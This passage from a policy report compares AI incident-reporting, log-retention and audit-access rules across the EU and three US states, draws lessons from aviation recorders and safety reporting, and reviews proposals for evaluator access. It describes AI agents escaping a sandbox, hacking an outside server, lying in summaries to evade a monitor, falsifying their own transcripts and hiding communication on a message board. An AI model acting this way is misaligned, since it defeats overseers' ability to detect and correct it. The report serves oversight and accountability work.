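From January 2028, Illinois will require an annual outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the audit as the main way the Illinois law goes beyond the other two. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that such laws have until now generally relied on developers' own documents and reports.

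The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid taking notes, making copies or removing anything. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings.

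The audit covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reporting is in a separate part, so the auditor does not formally have to check whether the developer reported every incident. However, the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow its own framework. An auditor could therefore argue that it needs to see alerts, dismissed alerts and some transcripts. The law doesn't settle how much raw evidence an auditor can demand, so the developer could reply that its written procedures and a few examples are enough.

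The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed in its report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report while the frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. The law sets no retention period for the logs that the auditor read. If the developer has deleted them and the auditor could not take notes, a later reader could not check the findings.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The emergency agency and the attorney general may request access to the report, but the developer can redact their copy too, so they may see no more of it than the public does.

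Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would replace the main parts of all three state laws. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require annual audits and make weight theft and loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to give licensed verification organisations access to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. This right of access would be much stronger than the one in Illinois, but verifiers could still read only what the developer had kept.

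### The duties compared

The table shows the main records that each law covers. "None stated" means that the law sets no minimum retention period for the developer.

| Record | Duty holder | Trigger | Minimum retention | Reader | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: logs of high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Use of the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | 6 months | Provider and deployer; regulators on request | None |
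| EU: incident documentation | Signatories of the Code | Serious incident | 5 years | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not normally |
| EU: model documentation | Signatories of the Code | Placing a model with systemic risk on the market | 10 years after that | AI Office, on request | Not normally |
| California: incident report | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident; 15 days from discovery | None stated | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals |
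| New York: incident report | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident; 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | None stated | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised totals |
| Illinois: incident report | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident; 72 hours from reasonable belief | None stated | Emergency agency and attorney general | Anonymised totals |
| All three states: summaries of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months | None stated | The state's responsible office | None |
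| All three states: redacted parts of published documents | Frontier developers | Redaction | 5 years | Developer; in Illinois also the auditor | Only a description of what is missing |
| Illinois: audit report | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | Deployment plus 5 years | Auditor and developer; officials may see a redacted copy | Summary and redacted copy |

Only the rule in the first row requires anyone to keep a sequential log. Its retention period is the shortest in the table, and it doesn't cover the tests in which most of the known agent incidents of 2026 took place.

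### One event under each law

A hypothetical incident shows how the rules would work once they are all in force. On 3 March 2028, a large developer in San Francisco gives an unreleased model a cybersecurity test. The model escapes from its sandbox, logs in to a small software firm's server with a password it found online, and reads 3,000 customer records. Its summary of the task includes the false statement that it used only the test network. Nobody is hurt, and the firm spends $200,000 on repairs.

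On 23 March, an employee reviewing network records notices the login and traces it to the test. On 27 March, staff read the transcript and find that the model wrote in its reasoning that a truthful summary would alert the monitor.

The test is not a high-risk use, so the EU's rules for high-risk AI do not require the developer to log it, report it or keep any records.

**Article 55 and the Code.** If the developer never intends to release the model, it probably has no duty to report. If the model were already on sale in Europe and the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would have to send a first report by 28 March, five days after learning of its model's involvement. It would then have to send regular updates and a final report, and keep the incident documentation for five years. It could include the transcript in that documentation, but the Code does not clearly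 require this.

Under California's law, the developer has to decide whether the false summary meets the deception clause. The model clearly deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke lies. The developer could still argue that a $200,000 break-in does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If it accepts that the clause applies, and it discovered the incident on 27 March, its report is due by 11 April. It need not report if it decides the clause does not apply. The law does not require it to record how it decided, unless its own safety framework does.

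New York's law applies only if the developer built or ran the model partly in the state. If so, the same question arises, but the deadline is 30 March. An official might argue that the period began earlier, on 23 March, if staff had learned enough by then to form a reasonable belief.

In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline also falls on 30 March. Later in the year, the auditor could ask how the developer identifies critical safety incidents and whether it followed its procedures in this case. To check, the auditor would need the transcript, the employee's notes and the reasons for any decision not to report.

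Suppose the developer deletes test transcripts after 14 days. The network record still shows the login, but the transcript and the summary disappeared on 17 March, six days before anyone noticed. Staff know that the model reached an outside server but not that it lied about doing so. Without evidence for the deception clause, the developer has no clear duty to report to any of the three states. It probably hasn't broken any retention rule either. By deleting its transcripts early, a developer can avoid learning the facts that would require it to report.

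Other laws may still apply. For example, the software firm might have to report a breach of personal data, and its own server logs would then become important evidence. But these laws would mainly produce information about the break-in, not about why the model lied.

### Demands for records so far

State attorneys general have tried to get or preserve OpenAI's records without waiting for new AI laws. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company some weeks later, according to The Next Web. Alabama isn't one of the three states with a frontier AI law of this kind, so its attorney general must be relying on other powers.

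A subpoena can in principle require a company to hand over logs, internal messages and drafts that no incident report would contain. But a subpoena, like a preservation hold, comes too late for anything the company has already deleted.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request documentation from providers of general-purpose models, along with any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, with access that may include the source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission could use them to obtain transcripts that the Code does not require developers to submit, as long as the AI Act covers the model and the transcripts still exist.

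Before the attack, developers had published little about how they would meet incident-reporting duties. A Future of Life Institute review that includes documents up to October 2025 found no public framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans, but outsiders can't check whether the company followed them unless it shares the plans and keeps a record of its decisions.

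### Reports or logs

The laws clearly emphasize written reports over the logs behind them. A developer in California could report an incident on time, describe it truthfully in three sentences, and delete the transcripts the next day without breaking SB 53, unless a preservation hold or its own framework required it to keep them.

That leaves most of the useful questions unanswered. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know about the Hugging Face attack: how secure the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how the company detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Transcripts would show the instructions and the agents' responses. Alerts and staff messages would show how long detection took, and older transcripts would show any earlier cases.

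Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require firms to publish agents' traces, which show what the engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outside experts could then check a company's account without its permission. But publication would be risky because a trace may contain working attack methods, passwords or a victim's private data. A company could remove these, but readers would then have to trust its redactions.

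A short first report is useful because an official dealing with an emergency needs a clear summary, and state offices have few people who could analyse the raw material. A notice with a date and a description also takes little effort to write, so Arnold and Llerena think lawmakers could require one for many more kinds of event. They would let developers send a simple notice while dealing with the problem and a fuller report afterwards.

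The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests because they might contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. Logs would be far more sensitive than the reports. A state agency that collected logs from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for thieves, and developers would have reason to worry about their trade secrets.

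A duty to hand over logs could also discourage developers from creating them. Some might stop recording a model's written reasoning if they expected every damaging sentence to reach a regulator. Lawmakers could set minimum logging standards, but a detailed list might soon be out of date. For example, if a 2024 rule had required companies to save each prompt and answer, it could have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents built on a package server.

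These are strong arguments against sending every log to the state, and stronger ones against publishing them. They are much weaker as arguments for letting a developer delete the transcripts behind a report it has just filed. The developer could keep those transcripts on its own systems, where they would be no more exposed than before, and an official or auditor could ask to see them if the report seemed incomplete. A rule requiring this would cover only incidents the developer had recognised. To preserve evidence of the others, the law would need to set a minimum retention period for all test transcripts, including the great majority that show no misconduct. Such a requirement is easier to defend for internal tests than for users' conversations, because most test transcripts contain little personal data.

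## How aviation separates flight recorders from safety reports

US aviation already has minimum retention rules of this kind. Airliners must carry recorders that run on every flight, and the law sets how many hours of data they must keep. Many airlines also analyse data from routine flights, and pilots send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. Advocates of better AI records often cite aviation as a model, and two of the logging designs for AI agents, *Agent Flight Recorder* and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, take their names from it.

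### The two flight recorders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US federal agency that investigates accidents. The NTSB's *Install Crash-Resistant Recorders and Establish Flight Data Monitoring Programs* explains that commercial airliners must carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The data recorder can withstand a crash and stores measurements such as altitude and speed. On US airliners, it must hold at least the last 25 hours of operation.

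The voice recorder captures what the pilots say to each other, to the cabin crew and over the radio. It also picks up background sounds, from which investigators can work out details such as engine speed or when the landing gear came down. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and overwrites its oldest audio once it is full.

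After an accident, the recorder usually goes to an NTSB laboratory. US law lets the agency inspect wreckage and company records and issue subpoenas, so it doesn't depend on airlines to cooperate voluntarily. It can't fine anyone or order an airline to change its procedures. The law also forbids the agency to publish cockpit audio, but the agency publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident.

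The FAA may not use voice recordings to impose civil penalties or to act against a pilot's licence. But the recorder goes back to its owner after the investigation, and the FAA says it has no control over what the owner then does with the data. Pilots' unions fear that employers will use longer recordings to discipline crews, and that crews will therefore talk less freely. The NTSB also wants cameras in cockpits, but the FAA has not required them, citing privacy, security and cost among its reasons.

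### Why two hours was too short

The first voice recorders held 30 minutes of audio, and the later standard was two hours. Two hours is normally enough for a serious crash, because the loss of electrical power stops the recorder and preserves the audio. After a lesser event the aircraft still has power, so the recorder keeps recording over the earlier audio until someone switches it off.

NTSB's *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018) describes three ways investigators lost recordings. Sometimes nobody realised until later that an event was serious. In other cases, the crew forgot to switch the recorder off after landing, or the flight went on for too long after the event.

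In October 2009, the pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 lost contact with air traffic control for 1 hour and 17 minutes and flew past their destination. The flight then continued for more than two hours, so its recorder kept only the last 30 minutes. Both pilots denied having fallen asleep and blamed distractions in the cockpit. The NTSB never established what had distracted them or why the distraction had lasted so long.

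An incident in San Francisco in July 2017 led to the 25-hour recommendation. An Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. The NTSB did not hear of the incident for 46 hours, and by then the audio was gone.

A 25-hour recorder might not have saved the San Francisco audio either. The NTSB acknowledges that in some of its cases the aircraft had operated for more than 25 hours before investigators knew enough to ask for the recording, and San Francisco is one of only two cases for which it lists a notification delay. The outcome depends on how many hours a day the aircraft was powered up. At 12 hours a day, the recorder would have run for 23 hours during the delay and kept the audio, but at 14 it would have run for about 27 and overwritten it.

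The NTSB had first tried to solve the problem with a procedure, recommending in 2002 that crews switch off the recorder immediately after any reportable event. If they were unsure whether an event was reportable, they were to save the audio first and decide later. The FAA advised airlines to add this to their checklists, but the NTSB counted 14 further losses between 2003 and 2018. Lost audio affected at least 14 more of its investigations after that, including those of seven close calls on runways in early 2023, according to The Independent's *Accident investigators push the FAA for better cockpit voice recorders*. The audio from Alaska Airlines flight 1282, which had a blowout in January 2024, was also overwritten.

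Congress passed a law in May 2024 requiring 25-hour recorders in new airliners from 16 May 2025 and in existing ones by May 2030. The FAA's rule, issued in February 2026, extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft in 2027 and 2029. A 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one when the manufacturer installs it in a new aircraft. A replacement for an old aircraft costs about $25,000, before any installation difficulties. The FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule, citing the cost of refitting the whole fleet as one reason.

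### Flight data from ordinary flights

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) is a voluntary programme in which airlines analyse data from routine flights. Many aircraft carry an extra device for this purpose, a quick access recorder, which can store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes how an airline turns them into evidence:

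1. Staff collect the data from the aircraft or receive it over a wireless link.
2. Software looks for "events", which are measurements beyond a limit that the airline has set, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach.
3. A team that includes pilots' representatives checks whether each event is real. An aircraft that moves across to a parallel runway, for instance, may look as though it has strayed off course.
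4. Analysts combine the valid events by airport, aircraft type or phase of flight and look for patterns.

The software also takes certain measurements on every flight, including flights that exceeded no limit. The airline uses these to see what normal flying looks like and to calculate how often flights exceed a limit.

The airline hides the crew's identity early on. One person, the gatekeeper, can still find out who was flying, but only for a limited time. The gatekeeper is normally a member of the pilots' union, and nobody may question a pilot about an event unless the gatekeeper agrees. Airlines can largely decide how long to keep the rest of the data.

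Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA that they would not continue their flight-data programmes without legal protection. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars it from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the FAA combined statistics and report any corrective action it takes. Only the airline sees the data from individual flights. If the airline ignores a safety problem in the data, the FAA can withdraw its approval, which ends the protection for data collected from then on.

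The public sees very little of this information. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) allows the agency to publish summaries that name no airline or pilot, for example to explain a new rule. Before the original 2003 order, airlines had not let even their combined statistics leave their premises.

### Reports to NASA

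In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December, but United shared the information only within the company. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report such events outside their own organisation. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run it because NASA had no power to regulate or punish anyone. ASRS analysts may not also work for the FAA or an airline.

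NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They merge reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis, which may include telephoning the reporter. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they can send an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

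NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy. After analyzing the report, it removes other identifying details, destroys the original and puts the edited version in a public database. Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. But NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

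The immunity is narrower than the word suggests. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator can still find that a pilot broke a rule, provided it learned of the violation from another source. It will waive the fine or licence suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
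- the pilot has not had another violation in the past five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

This gives pilots a good reason to report quickly, but it may also tempt some to describe their mistakes favourably. NASA does not verify the reports. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's measurements.

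The FAA also warns that the reports should not generally be used to work out trends, because many people who could report an event never do. By NASA's count, reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but this was probably because far fewer aircraft were flying during the pandemic, so the drop does not show that flying became safer by that much.

Between 2001 and 2004, NASA also tried to measure incident rates by surveying more than 29,000 pilots about the hours they had flown and the incidents they had seen. The hours flown provided a denominator for the rates. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a National Research Council review found the results unfit for measuring rates or trends. The council said that pilots would probably not have known the answers to some questions without an analysis of the flight afterwards.

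### One hazard in three records

An invented example shows how the records complement each other. Over a year, ASRS receives 12 reports of rushed, unstable approaches to runway A and four for runway B. The reports tell the airlines that unstable approaches are worth examining, and some pilots mention that controllers often change the runway late. The airlines then check their routine data:

| | Runway A | Runway B |
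|---|---|---|
| Reports to ASRS | 12 | 4 |
| Landings in the routine data | 60,000 | 4,000 |
| Unstable approaches | 600 | 200 |
| Rate | 1% | 5% |

Runway B has a third as many reports but five times the rate. If an aircraft later runs off the end of runway B, investigators can use the flight data recorder to find out how fast it was descending and the voice recorder to find out whether a late change of runway had distracted the crew. They could not tell from one accident how often late runway changes cause trouble.

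Real programmes have produced similar findings. The FAA says data on unstable approaches at particular airports and runways revealed weaknesses in airlines' checklists and training and in air traffic control procedures.

Because each record serves a different purpose, each can also have rules that suit its purpose. NASA can destroy the original reports because nobody relies on them to prove what happened in an accident. Airlines can hide pilots' names in the routine data because nobody needs the names to calculate a rate.

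### How well the comparison fits AI

Much of the case for copying aviation rests on its standard recorders and independent investigators. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had neither. They started with transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and the logs did not include times for individual actions. A regulator could require transcripts to include certain fields, and an investigator with the NTSB's powers could have demanded all of them on the first day. Neither change depends on AI resembling an aircraft, and some people are already calling for similar powers over AI developers.

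Aviation and AI development differ greatly in scale. The FAA estimates that about 23,000 aircraft in the US fleet carry voice recorders, whereas Anthropic's widened search covered 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million. ASRS analysts would need about 90 years to screen that many at the rate they receive reports. FOQA is a better model than ASRS for reviewing transcripts because software checks every flight and people look only at what it flags.

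FOQA is easier to automate, however, because a descent rate is a number, whereas deciding whether an agent deceived someone usually requires judgement. Some agent actions are just as easy to count, such as connecting to outside servers or using another team's access keys. Developers could count these on every run to get a rate as well as a list of bad cases.

Privacy limits how much of aviation's approach AI developers can copy. A cockpit recorder captures a few professionals at work, but AI transcripts may contain a stranger's medical history or a client's source code. NASA removes the names from safety reports and destroys the originals. Doing the same for agent incidents would be a mistake, because the transcript is often the only detailed evidence of what the agent did. Aviation's rules for recorders suit internal test transcripts much better.

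An aircraft also can't edit its own recorder, whereas some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. An AI flight recorder would therefore have to be stored where the agent can't alter it.

Aviation's immunity protections would be hard to transfer to AI development. ASRS protects people who could lose a licence, but AI engineers don't need one. They are more likely to fear their employer, and a regulator's promise of immunity would give them little protection from that. Protecting companies as FOQA protects airlines might bring in more data, but anonymity would be hard to keep with so few frontier developers. Any exception to this protection for deliberate acts would also need careful wording, since an AI agent may act deliberately when nobody at the company intended it to.

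The most useful lesson from the lost recordings is that AI developers need to retain logs automatically for at least as long as they take to discover incidents. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 resembled the near miss in San Francisco more than a crash, because nothing stopped working and nobody noticed for days or months. A developer that copied aviation's 25-hour recording period would have lost the start of almost all of them. Developers also cannot rely on staff to preserve logs as soon as something looks wrong, since even trained crews with a checklist sometimes failed to switch off the recorder.

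Developers also have a reason to act before regulators require them to, because rules can take years. The NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders in October 2018, and the FAA's final rule came more than seven years later.

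## Proposals for who may read which record, and for how long

Developers could adopt any of several proposals without waiting for regulators. Most would have developers keep complete logs for a limited time, show those logs to a few investigators under controls, and give everyone else a shorter account. The proposals differ in how much an investigator may see and who picks the records. In autumn 2026, evaluators were negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI over how much of an outside review the public should be able to read.

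### Full logs for a default period

Ezell and colleagues would have developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. They leave the number of days open but are specific about what to keep besides inputs and outputs:

- times, locations and anonymised codes for the user and session
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart
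- a change log for each new version of the model, covering its training data, its training methods and the code around it

The incident report would include the exact model version and settings such as the random seed, so that an investigator could try to reproduce the run.

An extension protects only events that someone flags before the default period ends. Ezell and colleagues point to Anthropic's 30-day period for user data as a model, but several incidents in 2026 took longer than that to come to light. They also suggest that developers could keep logs for longer wherever agents do risky work, such as making purchases or reading about weapons, even if nobody has reported a problem. This would help more in such cases, and cybersecurity tests would be an obvious addition to the list of risky work.

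A full investigation may be impossible when a customer has a zero data retention agreement. Ezell and colleagues would therefore limit who can get such an agreement, which might prevent some misuse but would not recover any evidence.

### METR's framework for investigations

METR's framework, published on 28 July 2026, starts from the questions an investigation should answer. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, and whether copies of the model colluded. METR also wants them to examine the origin of the behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

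Complete transcripts can answer many of the questions about behaviour. METR wants staff interviews, access to the models and searches of the training data mainly to answer the rest. Investigators would have a language model label and count similar episodes in the training data. If it found 40 in two million training runs, they would have a rate as well as examples. A more demanding test, called an ablation, removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

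*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a reason for going this far. A model may do something harmful for a benign reason, and researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. By contrast, when Anthropic re-ran the models involved in its own incidents, the results cast doubt on its first, more reassuring account. In either case, someone with only the transcript could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

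METR's requests also affect what a developer has to preserve. A transcript kept for a year is much less useful if the developer has deleted the training data, the test environment or the model version that produced it. A preservation hold would need to cover all of these.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. That is sensible as long as the developer still carries out the full investigation.

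### Auditors inside the company

A developer can also set up an internal audit team, which checks other departments' work and normally reports to the board instead of to those departments' managers. The team could do weekly reviews of user conversations and staff messages that the company would never show an outsider. It could check that the logs capture what they should, that deletion runs on time, and that reviewers have good reasons for dismissing alerts. But the team's members are company employees, and outsiders rarely see their findings. An outside auditor could use the team's files to decide where to look, but should still check some of the underlying evidence.

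Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's monitors and on how staff respond to warnings, which nobody can assess from the model alone. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the agent incidents of 2026 support its argument.

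Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Such broad access largely prevents the company from choosing which records evaluators see, because they can look for records nobody has offered them.

Employee-level access does not solve the problem of volume. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs on METR's team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." If all six read transcripts for eight hours a day, at ten minutes each, they would read about 72,000 in a working year. Anthropic's widened search for incidents covered 481 million, about 6,700 times as many. The team will have to rely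 on searches and samples like everyone else, though it can choose its own.

Embedded researchers can also test whether anyone would notice an incident. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Trading access for data and computing power

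Developers resist letting outsiders see inside their models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this access helps auditors on three tasks, varying the auditors' data and computing power at the same time. They cite earlier work on tiers of access, including *Frontier AI auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), on outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. According to some of this earlier work, the access needed depends on the type of research.

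The "auditor" in these experiments is a detector, a small neural network trained for the task. Its resources are the level of access ℓ, the number of queries or transcripts n, and its own size p, which stands for computing power. P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score among the detector designs tried with those resources. All the combinations that reach the same score c form a level curve, like a contour line on a map:

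**P(ℓ, n, p) = c**

An auditor can trade data for access, or access for data, if the same level curve includes one combination with much data and little access and another with little data and much access. If more of a resource leaves the score unchanged, the auditor has no reason to bargain for it. Goyal and colleagues doubt that real trade-offs follow a neat formula, so they measured the curves, and the result is empirical rather than a theorem. P is a lower bound, because someone might design a better detector.

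Data and computing power mattered most for estimating whether a classifier favours one group over another. Access to the model's internals added little, because the outputs contain the information needed for the estimate.

The second task was to catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors given only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had. They improved only when given more of the model's calculations.

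The third task was to detect lies by four language models. Each score below is the average chance that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A hidden layer is one stage of a model's internal calculations.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

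On average, access to one hidden layer helped as much as having more than 30 times as many transcripts. Access to further layers added almost nothing, so an auditor may not need to see every layer. A developer that refuses to give access to its model's hidden layers could partly make up for that by providing more transcripts.

This trade-off between access and data may not hold in a real investigation. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the detectors were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and an agent's next deception may well be of a new kind. The first two tasks also used very small classifiers, not language models.

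Records of other events also cannot replace a missing record of a particular event. If a developer deletes the transcript of a run, thousands of other transcripts cannot show what the agent wrote in it. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to logs and documents, but they have not tried it.

### Five ways to show a record

| Form of access | Who selects | What a developer could leave out unseen |
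|---|---|---|
| Reading on the developer's premises | The auditor, from what the developer has made available | Records it never made available |
| Secure remote queries | The auditor writes the search; the developer's software runs it | Records missing from the database it searches |
| Random samples | The auditor draws the numbers | Records that it never numbered |
| Redacted extracts | The developer | What came before and after the extract, and other runs |
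| Published summaries | The developer | Almost anything, including whole incidents |

Reading the records on site is the best way to reconstruct an event, but its value depends on how the developer assembled the files. The investigators at OpenAI found the gap in their first set of files only because they could compare those files with the agents' message board.

With remote queries, the auditor sends a question and gets back a count or a few redacted lines, so the transcripts stay where they are. An auditor might ask how many runs in March used another team's access key and learn that 17 did. Repeated queries can still reveal private facts. Suppose one query finds 41 conversations that mention a rare disease, and the same query excluding one small firm's staff finds 40. The auditor then knows that someone at that firm discussed the disease.

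The usual defence is to withhold small counts, but an auditor may be looking for them. The three incidents Anthropic found in July involved only six runs, so a rule that suppressed counts below ten would have hidden them. Such a rule makes sense for user conversations but much less sense for internal tests.

Random samples are better for estimating rates than for finding rare events. A developer that has already given an outsider a count and a hash of its records can't easily manipulate the samples.

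Most people will only ever see extracts and summaries. An auditor who has read the full transcript can make an extract more trustworthy by stating publicly whether it is fair and whether anything important is missing.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that one record rarely suits every reader. Auditors need to know which permissions and policies applied when an agent acted. Someone whose booking an agent cancelled may need to see only that action, the authority behind it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo would give each group its own view of the record, with all views of an action linked to the same identifier. That person could then quote the identifier in a complaint, and an auditor could use it to find the full log.

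Of the 63 public papers and documents examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only one clearly showed a way for users or affected people to challenge an action. The sample favoured technical detail, and companies may have complaint procedures they don't describe. Still, the gap suggests that published designs make little provision for readers outside the company.

### Reasons to restrict access

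Privacy is the strongest reason to restrict access to user conversations. It also matters for internal tests, because an agent that breaks into a real company may copy customers' data into its transcript. Developers can give most readers copies with that data removed and let a few investigators see the original transcript on site.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary API access lets people extract training data or train a rival model. Transcripts of an unreleased model's reasoning might reveal far more. But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person familiar with past dealings says that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. A blanket exception for trade secrets could therefore remove the main evidence from a report.

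Companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. But staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who works at only one lab can't compare its practices with another's.

Every outside reader is another possible target for thieves. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It describes the consequences as limited and treats both incidents as near misses. The risk of theft is a good reason to make auditors read raw logs on the developer's systems, but a poor reason to withhold the logs entirely. OpenAI's agents showed that the developer's systems are not perfectly safe either.

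Staff may also write less if they expect outsiders to read their messages. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. This objection applies to staff messages and drafts of incident records, but it has little force against giving outsiders access to agents' transcripts, which software records automatically. Developers could give auditors the transcripts routinely and require a stronger reason before handing over staff messages.

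### The dispute over what gets published

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

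Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship.

OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

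More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter that lists independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as evaluators' own minimum conditions. According to Tom's Guide, the evaluators behind the letter also think embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, may not meet that last condition, because it belongs to Accenture, a consulting company that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. If Faculty also counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could have the right to approve its reports. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

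METR has published its findings under very different terms. For its Frontier Risk Report in May, companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had the strongest rights, in a review that METR published on 20 October. It could redact any part of the review or veto its publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

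A company's veto can affect a report even if it is never used, because reviewers may soften a passage to avoid a dispute. Readers also can't tell how many reviews a company has vetoed unless they know those reviews existed. Evaluators could partly solve this by announcing each review, with its scope and expected date, before they start, so that readers would notice a missing report.

The terms of the Frontier Risk Report are a reasonable compromise, since they let a company protect a secret without rewriting the conclusion. Readers still have to trust a conclusion whose evidence they can't see, so the evaluator should be free to say what it could not check and which conclusions rest on withheld material. Otherwise companies could use confidentiality to make a weak case look complete.

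Neither side can appeal to an agreed standard. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a drawback, because the labs could control it.

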